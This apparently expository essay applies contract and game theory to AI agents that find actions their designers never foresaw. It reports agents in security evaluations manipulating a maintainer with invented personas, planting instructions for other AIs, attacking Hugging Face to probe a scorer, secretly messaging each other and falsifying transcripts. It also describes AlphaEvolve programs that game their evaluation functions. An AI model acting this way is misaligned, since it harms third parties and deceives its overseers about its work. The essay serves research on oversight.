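If a manager never thought of the action, her game tree has no branch for it. If she thought of it but believed the files were locked, the branch is there but her beliefs about it are wrong, and she could have corrected them by trying to edit a file herself. If she forbade the action, she faces what economists call hidden action or moral hazard. She knows what the agent could do but can't see whether he does it, so she has to watch him or change his incentives.

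The program passes its tests in every case, so a manager who looks only at results can't tell the cases apart. Someone studying the incident later can't tell from the agent's conduct whether the manager had thought of the action, and needs records from before the incident. A written ban or risk assessment would show that she had.

A manager can use a broad ban to forbid actions she hasn't thought of. For example, "Change nothing but the program" forbids editing the tests even if that never occurred to her, although she then won't know to watch for it.

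### Hacking tests with open internet access

On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent in a hacking exercise had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

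The exercise took place on two simulated networks, where agents had to solve a security challenge such as finding protected data. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, across ten of the runs.

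| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other actions included sending harmful files to real people and planting instructions for other AI systems. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The other five models stayed in scope in every run, but this is weak evidence that they always would, since they averaged only about nine runs each. A model with a 25% chance of going out of scope in each run would still have about a 7.5% chance of staying in scope in all nine.

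AISI's account mostly fits the second situation, in which the designer thought of the action but misjudged it. AISI had considered the risk of internet access for earlier models and accepted it, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed this instruction. Some details may still have been new to AISI, which had never seen an agent manipulate real people in this way. Although AISI had not forbidden the conduct, it broke the terms of service of GitHub, which hosted the project.

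On his blog, Simon Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. This is easier to say after the event, but if the attacks seemed obvious to a programmer reading the report, a security institute could probably have conceived of them.

The agents may also have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. AISI can't say to what extent they did, or when they understood that the targets were real. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe no solution existed within the rules. These errors can't be the whole explanation, because agents in other runs went out of scope even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

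Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a simpler explanation in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees the incident as a new case of reward hacking in a deliberately permissive setting, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it. Her explanation fits AISI's exercise well. But *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, from the security company Irregular, reports that agents given ordinary office tasks and no instructions about security also resorted to attacks when something blocked their way. Some of Irregular's prompts urged the agents to be creative or called the task urgent, as prompts for working agents often do.

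In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, argues that agents' tendency to take unauthorized routes must be hard to remove. Agents from several developers have taken such routes, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. The recent cases mostly come from security tests, however, so they can't show how common the behavior is in everyday use.

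Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating the incidents as one problem. AISI deliberately gave its test internet access, whereas Anthropic and Meta connected theirs by accident. In Meta's case, the model then exploited a weakness at another company. A designer who wrongly believes that a test is offline has considered internet access but is mistaken about whether the test has it. This is the easiest of these errors to correct, because someone can check the connection by trying to load a web page before the test starts.

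### Agents that were meant to work alone

Earlier in July 2026, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code as proof of success. The agents were not supposed to contact one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal system for installing software, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

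These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Statements here about what the agents believed or wanted refer to that reasoning, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

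The benchmark's creators estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass, and within hours of starting the message board they had worked out how to generate the hidden codes directly. They did not simply submit the codes, because they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how this scorer worked.

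OpenAI's version of the benchmark included no such check, so the codes would have earned full marks. The mistake resembles the Federal Reserve's belief about low inflation. Submitting a code would have tested the agents' belief, but an agent stopped running once it submitted, so it couldn't tell the others what happened. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried to solve this by arranging for information to reach the message board after they stopped. One of them revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but METR describes no experiment that exposed the mistake.

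OpenAI's instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The attack therefore belongs to the third situation, even if nobody at OpenAI had imagined it in detail. The agents also understood that the attack was outside their task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that they often described their conduct as unintended, and it saw none that considered the attack part of the task. The messages are closer to the second situation. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, so it presumably had some idea that they could communicate, but it may never have thought that they could do so by installing software.

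The warning may have failed because of the way it treated impossible tasks. Suppose an agent cares only about passing. It passes with probability h if it follows the rules, while a forbidden route always works unless a check catches it, which happens with probability c. The forbidden route is then better if

1 − c > h.

If an agent working honestly passes 60% of the time, a check that catches more than 40% of cheating is enough to deter it from cheating. If the task is impossible, honest work never passes, so being caught and failed leaves the agent no worse off, and it does better by cheating unless the check always catches it. Deterrence then requires an extra penalty for being caught of more than (1 − c)/c times the reward for passing, where c is the fraction of cheating the check catches. The penalty must exceed the reward itself if the check catches half of all cheating, and nine times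 the reward if it catches a tenth.

Removing impossible tasks would help, and AISI now plans to check that its own tasks can be solved by the intended route. This is hard for ExploitGym, because establishing whether a flaw can be exploited can take a lot of work.

This simple calculation leaves out the agents' concern for one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, usually after concluding that they had little left to lose. Agents also shared their discoveries. One that found a weakness at Hugging Face posted it for everyone. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. The discovery models don't describe this way of spreading discoveries. In Schipper's model a player becomes aware of an action by seeing its effects, and in the work of Innes and Lascarides an expert points it out.

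Ethical objections rarely stopped the agents. One agent recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be manipulation. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 did something much worse to the maintainer. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but none of them did so.

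METR had too much material to read, so it left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the rest ran on an OpenAI research model that was not intended for release. The analysis agents overlooked data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR reports, for example, that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack partly to get information about the scorer, but its staff had no time to check the classification behind that figure. The counts of agents and messages are more reliable.

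The Hugging Face attack surprised even some people who follow AI closely. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls it "a major warning shot", though she may have considered the possibility before.

### Loopholes in mathematical searches

The clearest cases of unawareness come from AlphaEvolve, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes as a generic evolutionary coding agent. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores programs. Language models then propose changes to the program, and the system builds on the versions that score well.

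*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Reward hacks were frequent, although the paper doesn't count them. One participant reported that a program had created its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Suppose, for example, that the task is to find as many points as possible that satisfy some rule, and the evaluation function checks each point and then uses the list's length as the score. A program could return ten valid points in a list that gives its length as 1,000, and score 1,000.

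AlphaEvolve cannot alter the evaluation function, and in this example the function runs exactly as written. Its author assumed that "length" would keep its usual meaning. Few people would think to write that assumption down, let alone estimate the chance that it fails.

AlphaEvolve's developers had seen many such tricks before and put the common ones into the prompt of a "critique agent", which examines each experiment before it starts. This caught many problems, but reward hacks remained common. A list of known tricks can't be expected to catch new ones, though the paper doesn't report how many of the remaining hacks were new and how many were known tricks that the critique agent missed. Awareness of these tricks also depends on the person, since one that was familiar to the developers could be unknown to a mathematician using the system for the first time.

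The programs often ran to more than a thousand lines, so participants rarely read them and instead looked at the scores, pictures of the results and the mathematical objects themselves. One participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating".

A known mathematical limit sometimes makes cheating obvious. In three dimensions, at most 12 equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, so a program that reports 13 must have found a loophole, just as the principal learned from a payoff of 0 that the agent had another action. This check doesn't catch a program that falsely reports 12, and for open problems nobody knows the limit.

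Participants also worked out what they wanted as they went. One was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) that would cut every edge of a shape. The search made little progress because near-solutions scored nothing, so the participant asked about partial scores. A change like this can help the search, but it can also create new ways to score without solving the problem. The participant warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them, and one of AlphaEvolve's developers suggested a heavy penalty for each edge missed.

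Dharna and colleagues claim that foundation models, large models trained on internet data, have not removed the older failures of reward-driven learning and can "supercharge" them. AlphaEvolve's reward hacks support the claim that these failures persist. Bäuerle and colleagues think these hacks can be especially ingenious because a language model writes the changes, whereas Layzell's search could only alter and combine switch settings. Neither paper shows whether such failures have become more frequent.

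### Whether finding and patching must end

Developers usually respond to an incident by finding out what the agent did, blocking the method it used and retraining the model. OpenAI's experience in July was less encouraging than Schipper's proof that discovery must end, which might suggest that this cycle eventually stops producing surprises. In June, agents were already using the software installation system to exchange messages, and some had gained administrator access to it. On July 6 OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages, and addressed the weakness that had given agents administrator access. It restarted its experiments the next day. By July 8 new agents were exchanging messages again, using a method that needed only the ordinary permissions for installing software.

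The new agents had no messages from the old ones to learn from, but the same model in the same surroundings can come up with the same idea again. Deleting what agents have written therefore does not stop later agents from working it out themselves. Two agents on the new board invented personal mailboxes within a few hours of each other, apparently independently.

Schipper's proof requires a fixed, finite game tree and players who never forget. Finding an unlisted action makes the designer more aware, as in his model, but the model has no counterpart to patching or retraining. A patch removes a branch from the true tree and may add others, as the partial scores could have. Retraining changes how often the agent chooses a branch but leaves the tree unchanged.

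A new model also changes what is possible in practice, because it may carry out plans that the old one would have bungled, even though both can write the same strings. One could restore the proof by putting every string up to some length into a single tree. The designer's discoveries would then have to end eventually, but there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible commands of only 20 tokens, so the end could be too far off to matter.

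A simple calculation shows how the cycle might go instead. Suppose each new model can use ten routes that no earlier model could, and the developer closes half of all open routes before the next one arrives. The number still open after each round is then 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, approaching 10. If the developer kept the first model, the number would fall from 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, and patching would soon be finished. With new models, the backlog stops growing but never disappears. (The numbers are invented, and a developer who closed a fixed number of routes each time could fall further and further behind.)

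A developer may also stop finding out-of-scope actions while the model still takes them. GPT-5.6 Sol went out of scope in one of its 35 runs. If that is its true rate, there is a 56% chance that 20 further runs would show no out-of-scope actions. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for conduct that nobody noticed at the time.

There is little evidence on whether retraining removes such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks outside researchers should ask, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered neither question. Hobbhahn says of unauthorized conduct in general that "currently we don't know how to get rid of it".

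Retraining also depends on accurate records, because a developer can penalize only what it can see. The agents in the Hugging Face incident thought a scorer would read their transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of a command or its result. The falsifications METR found were only small, obvious tests, all apparently aimed at the automatic scorer and not at people, but METR can't rule out better-hidden ones. Actually checking the transcripts would have caught some of the cheating, but it would also have given agents a real reason to falsify them.

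AISI has partly stopped relying on the cycle. It now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. It also recommends that evaluators assume a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance how far it could go. Restricting access makes tests less realistic, but it can prevent actions nobody has thought of, as long as they depend on the missing access.

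## Contracts for an agent whose actions are only partly known

A principal can choose a payment rule that protects her whatever the agent finds to do, instead of limiting his options by restricting his access. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies how well this can work when she knows only some of the actions available to him.

In Carroll's model, an action consists of a cost to the agent and a probability distribution over output. The principal sees the output but not the action, and pays the agent w(y) when output is y. Neither pay (limited liability) nor output can be negative. Both parties care only about their average payoff. The principal knows a set of actions A₀. The agent's real set contains those actions and may contain any others. Unlike the principal in the delegation game, she suspects that there are actions she hasn't thought of, but she has no probabilities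 for them. She therefore judges each contract by her average profit under the worst set of actions the agent could have.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose she knows of one action, with an average output of 100 and a cost of 25, and pays the agent a share α of whatever he produces. (The numbers in this section are illustrative.) She can work out a guarantee in three steps:

- The known action would give him 100α − 25, so any action he prefers must give him at least that.
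- Actions never have a negative cost, so his average pay is also at least 100α − 25.
- She keeps 1 − α for every α she pays him, so her average profit is at least (1 − α)/α times that amount.

For a known action with average output y and cost c, the guarantee is (1 − α)(y − c/α).

| Agent's share | His payoff from the known action | Her profit if he uses it | Her guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
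| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

A small share leaves her with most of the output but gives him little reason to produce any. Multiplying out the formula gives y + c − αy − c/α, which is largest at α = √(c/y), where the guarantee is (√y − √c)². In the example, the best share is one half and the guarantee is (10 − 5)² = 25. The worst case for that share is a free action with an average output just above 50. The agent prefers it to the known action, and she is left with about 25.

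If she knows several actions, she should base the share on the one with the largest √y − √c, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose she also knows an action with an average output of 64 and a cost of 4. Its surplus is 60, compared with 75 for the first action, but a 25% share now guarantees her (8 − 2)² = 36. Her guarantee depends on the agent's fallback, and the lower-cost action gives him a better fallback for each unit she pays him.

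### Why no other contract guarantees more

A bonus that looks cheaper than a share can earn the principal much less if the agent has an action she doesn't know about. If the known action always produces 100 and costs him 25, she could pay him 25 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise. This just covers his cost and leaves her with 75. But if he also has a free action that produces 100 once in a hundred tries, he takes it, because it gives him 0.25 on average while the known action gives him nothing after costs. Her expected profit falls from 75 to 0.75.

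A bonus of 26 would deter him from this gamble, but not from a free action that succeeds one time in 20. The larger the bonus, the more reliable a free action has to be to tempt him. With a bonus of 50, the action must succeed at least half the time, which guarantees her 25, the same as a half share. The first bonus therefore failed only because it was too small.

Bonuses do worse when the known action's output varies. Suppose it produces 50 or 150 with equal probability, and she pays him 75 for an output of 150 and nothing for less. The known action now gives the agent 37.5 − 25 = 12.5 on average. A free action that produces 150 one time in six and otherwise nothing gives each of them 12.5 on average. The best bonus of this kind, about 87, guarantees her 13.4. A half share still guarantees her 25, because it also rewards him for an output of 50.

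Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, as long as some known action has an average output above its cost. He assumes that an agent who is indifferent between actions picks the better one for the principal. The proof takes any contract and improves it. On a graph of pay against output, each action is a point showing its average output and average pay. The agent will accept only points where his pay is at least what the known actions would give him after costs. One of these points leaves the principal with the least. Carroll shows that, apart from some special cases, a straight line passes through this point and lies on or above the contract at every level of output.

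The principal can use this line as her new contract. It never pays the agent less than the old contract, so his fallback is at least as good. Her profit rises in a fixed proportion to his pay along the line, so a better fallback for him can't reduce her guarantee. If the line pays something even for zero output, she can subtract that amount from every payment without changing his choice. For the bonus of 75, the line runs from no pay at zero output to 75 at an output of 150, so the agent gets half of the output.

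The theorem covers contracts that involve no chance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that the principal can do strictly better by choosing at random between linear contracts, whenever the best linear contract pays a positive share. In the first example, she could toss a coin to choose between shares of 40% and 60%, and tell the agent the result before he acts. The worst case for a 40% share is a free action with an average output of 37.5, but at 60% he would ignore it and use the known action. The worst single action for the two shares together is a free one with an average output of about 58.3, which leaves her with 35 at the 40% share and 23.3 at the 60% share. Her guarantee rises from 25 to about 29, provided that his set of actions does not depend on the toss. According to *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024), the advantage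 of randomizing can be arbitrarily large even if she knows only one useful action.

### Whether the worst case is too cautious

An obvious objection is that the worst case may be very unlikely. If the agent has only the known action, the principal earns 25 less with a half share than with the small bonus. Suppose she thinks the only other action he might have is the one-in-a-hundred gamble, with probability q. The bonus would then earn her 75 − 74.25q on average, while the half share would earn her 50, because he would not choose the gamble. The bonus is better if q is below about 34%. A principal who could list the possible actions and estimate their probabilities should do so, and ignore the worst case.

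Carroll's principal can't, because such a calculation can't include an action she has never thought of. Carroll also responds to the complaint that the model lets the agent produce large amounts of output for free. A linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output. If every unit of output costs the agent at least 0.1, for example, the guarantee from a half share rises from 25 to 31.25. The result also holds if the agent has at most one action the principal doesn't know about, provided that action could be almost anything.

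People who can't describe their problem precisely may settle for a solution that does reasonably well across many rough descriptions of it, and linear contracts give the best guarantee of that kind. Carroll does not claim that people literally maximize a worst case. This argument seems a good defence of sharing output, but a weaker one of any particular share. In the first example, a 25% share would be best if the principal knew that there were no hidden actions, but it guarantees her nothing if there are some. Carroll warns against using the theorem to justify models that assume full knowledge and then consider only linear contracts.

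*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) also finds that a linear contract has the best guarantee, in this case when the principal knows every action's cost and average result but not how the results vary. But *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that the gap between linear and optimal contracts can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of actions.

*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a principal who hires a series of agents and may learn about unknown actions from what earlier agents did, which could let her be less cautious over time. If one agent's actions reveal nothing about the next agent's, she does best by offering Carroll's contract every time. A developer that replaces one AI model with a more capable one may be partly in this position.

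### Actions that do severe harm

The guarantee also depends on output never falling below zero. Suppose the agent is paid half the output and finds a free gamble that is equally likely to produce +200 or −10,000. His pay can't be negative, so he gets 100 or nothing. He expects 50, twice what the known action gives him, so he takes the gamble. The principal gets 100 or −10,000, an average loss of 4,950.

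Carroll points out that setting the lowest output at zero is only a convention. If the minimum is some other number, the best contract pays a share of output above it. The theorem still holds, but the guarantee may be worthless. With a minimum of −10,000, the known action's output is 10,100 above the minimum, and the best share is about 5%. This pays the agent about 502 for work that produces 100. The principal's guaranteed result is a loss of about 880, so she would do better not to hire him.

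If the worst possible output is −L, the principal's best guarantee is y + c − 2√(c(y + L)). This is positive only if L is less than (y − c)²/(4c), which is 56.25 in the example. The principal can tolerate a larger possible loss when the known action costs the agent less. If it cost 1 instead of 25, the limit would be about 2,450.

Private benefits cause a similar problem. If an unknown action might be worth up to B to the agent apart from his pay, the effect is the same as adding B to the cost of the known action. With a B of 39, the best share to give the agent rises to 80% and the principal's guaranteed profit falls to 4. If B is 75 or more, no contract guarantees her any profit. Carroll therefore considers the model unsuitable for cases where the agent might be able to steal all the output.

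UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of a research agenda on AI alignment, lists the severe-harm case as an open problem. It notes that Carroll's result excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which nobody should exclude for an AI agent. The problem is to find the best mechanism when reducing the probability of harm also makes the model less useful.

Carroll's model can represent part of this trade-off. Suppose one sandbox limits the possible loss to 20 but reduces the known action's output to 80, while a stricter one prevents any loss but reduces output to 64. The action costs the agent 25 in both cases. The guarantees are 105 − 2√(25 × 100) = 5 and (8 − 5)² = 9, respectively, so the stricter sandbox is better, and both are better than not delegating. But this calculation requires a reliable limit on the damage, which is hard to establish for actions nobody has thought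 of.

AISI has also funded work on the problem. Its first 60 alignment grants, announced in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, include a project by Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues on balancing capability and safety. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies an AI agent whose preferences and feasible actions are both unknown to the designer. The agent can conceal an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The designer asks the agent what it can do, for example through an evaluation, and then decides which actions to permit or reward.

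In the main example, the designer wants the agent's action to match the state of the world, while the agent wants it to differ from the state by a fixed amount, called its bias. If more capable agents are less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew each agent's ability and bias. But if they are more biased, asking agents is useless, and she can do no better than give them all the same set of permitted actions. The second result would be discouraging if the most capable models were also the hardest to align.

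These results answer only part of AISI's question. Bergemann and colleagues assume a known, finite list of every action any agent might have, and a designer who has a probability for each agent she might face. She may not know whether her agent can sabotage her, but sabotage has to be on the list. Carroll's principal has neither the list nor the probabilities. Bergemann and colleagues also call their paper preliminary, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats it as a static benchmark for situations where control changes over time.

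Another option is to drop limited liability. If the agent also bore half of any loss, the gamble would be worth 50 − 2,500 = −2,450 to him, and he would refuse it. The principal would again be guaranteed 25, however low output could go, because her payoff would again be a fixed multiple of the agent's. A human agent usually can't pay for a loss of 10,000. A designer who trains an AI system can set penalties as large as she likes, which is why Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards as free and unlimited.

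However, the penalty must depend on something the designer measures. The household robot's camera would record a mug swept into a cupboard as output. Carroll's guarantee allows for unknown actions but assumes that y is what the principal cares about. A learner that works by trial and error must also experience a penalty, or something similar enough to it, before the penalty can change its behaviour. This is a problem for a loss as large as 10,000, because the learner might have to cause one before it learns to avoid it.

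### Asking the agent what is missing

The simplest way to find out about a missing action might be to ask the agent, who knows what he can do. In Carroll's model, a principal who learned the agent's actions before choosing a contract could always guarantee herself more than 25. But Carroll proves that offering several contracts and letting the agent pick one guarantees her no more than the best single contract does, because the agent picks whichever suits him.

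Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, study when an agent will tell a principal about possibilities she has not thought of. The principal buys goods from a contractor and is unaware of some of the costs he might have, as a government might be when ordering a new weapon system. Before she makes an offer, the contractor can tell her about further possible costs. He can't invent impossible costs, and mentioning a cost does not prove that he has it.

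A simplified version shows the contractor's incentives. A buyer values one job at 75 and offers a single price, which must be a multiple of ten. She thinks the contractor's cost is equally likely to be 19 or 39. She offers 40, which always gets the job done and leaves her with 35, because a price of 20 would get it done only half the time and leave her with 27.5 on average. Suppose a disclosure then adds a third possible cost, and she considers all three equally likely, ignoring what his decision to speak might reveal.

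| What he tells her | Her new offer | Effect on him |
|---|---|---|
| His cost could be 49 | 50 | A contractor with this cost now accepts and earns 1; the other two each earn 10 more |
| His cost could be 9 | 20 | A contractor with this cost earns 11 instead of 31 |

The contractor with a cost of 49 tells the buyer about it because he would otherwise get no work. The one with a cost of 9 doesn't, because he profits from her ignorance. Francetich and Schipper find the same pattern in their fuller model, where the buyer also chooses quantities and draws conclusions from the disclosure itself. When she is unaware only of high costs, every contractor with such a cost wants to tell her, but when she is unaware only of low costs, no contractor does.

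With three possible costs, the two cheaper contractors also benefit when the principal learns of a more expensive one, because they look better by comparison. With more than three, a cheaper contractor may not benefit, because the principal may conclude that costs are probably high and stop offering a contract suited to that contractor, who then has to accept one meant for another.

The model concerns costs, but the same reasoning applies to actions. An agent has a reason to disclose an action if the principal's ignorance of it prevents a deal that would benefit him, but not if he profits from her ignorance, as with middle in the delegation game. So a designer who simply asks the agent which actions she has omitted will tend to hear about the ones that matter least for her protection.

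The principal could instead pay for disclosure. Francetich and Schipper describe a 2024 proposal by Piermont in which an expert can reveal new considerations one round at a time, and the decision maker may offer a new contract after each round. In a 2020 scheme by Herweg and Schmidt, a neutral arbitrator deals with design flaws that only the seller may have noticed. The contract need not describe the flaws in advance, but they must be verifiable afterwards, and in practice the parties to such contracts often disagree about this.

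### Terms that nobody wrote down

Most human contracts leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply what economists and lawyers know about such contracts to the rewards that designers give AI systems. Designers can't think of every circumstance, some of what they want would take too much work to specify, and they don't know how to express some of it as a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" rather than a sign of careless engineering.

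One lesson they take from economics is that stronger incentives can do damage when part of the job is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by test results encourages them to neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. This limits the use of Carroll's contract, which pays a share of measured output. Another economic solution is to sell the business to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of his decisions. For an AI system, they say, this would mean giving it the true human utility function, which designers don't know how to write.

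Their main proposal comes from law. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. It will knock the vase over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover with the same contract will walk around it. Courts and custom add implied terms to his contract, and if he breaks the vase he may have to pay for it, lose his job or feel ashamed.

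These penalties restore some of the deterrence that limited liability removes. In the gamble with a possible loss of 10,000, an agent who expected to suffer even 1% of the harm, for instance through a damaged reputation, would value the gamble at 50 − 50 = 0 and prefer the known action, which gives him 25. This works even if the principal doesn't foresee the gamble, as long as the agent sees that other people would condemn it.

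Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on such outside norms. The system would need to predict how a community would judge an action in its context, and count expected disapproval against the action. They think programming a particular set of norms into a system would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the patients consider the vase sacred.

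A system can understand the unwritten terms of its task without giving them enough weight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently understood these terms, as well as some written ones, but gave them too little weight, so better knowledge of human norms would not have been enough to stop them.
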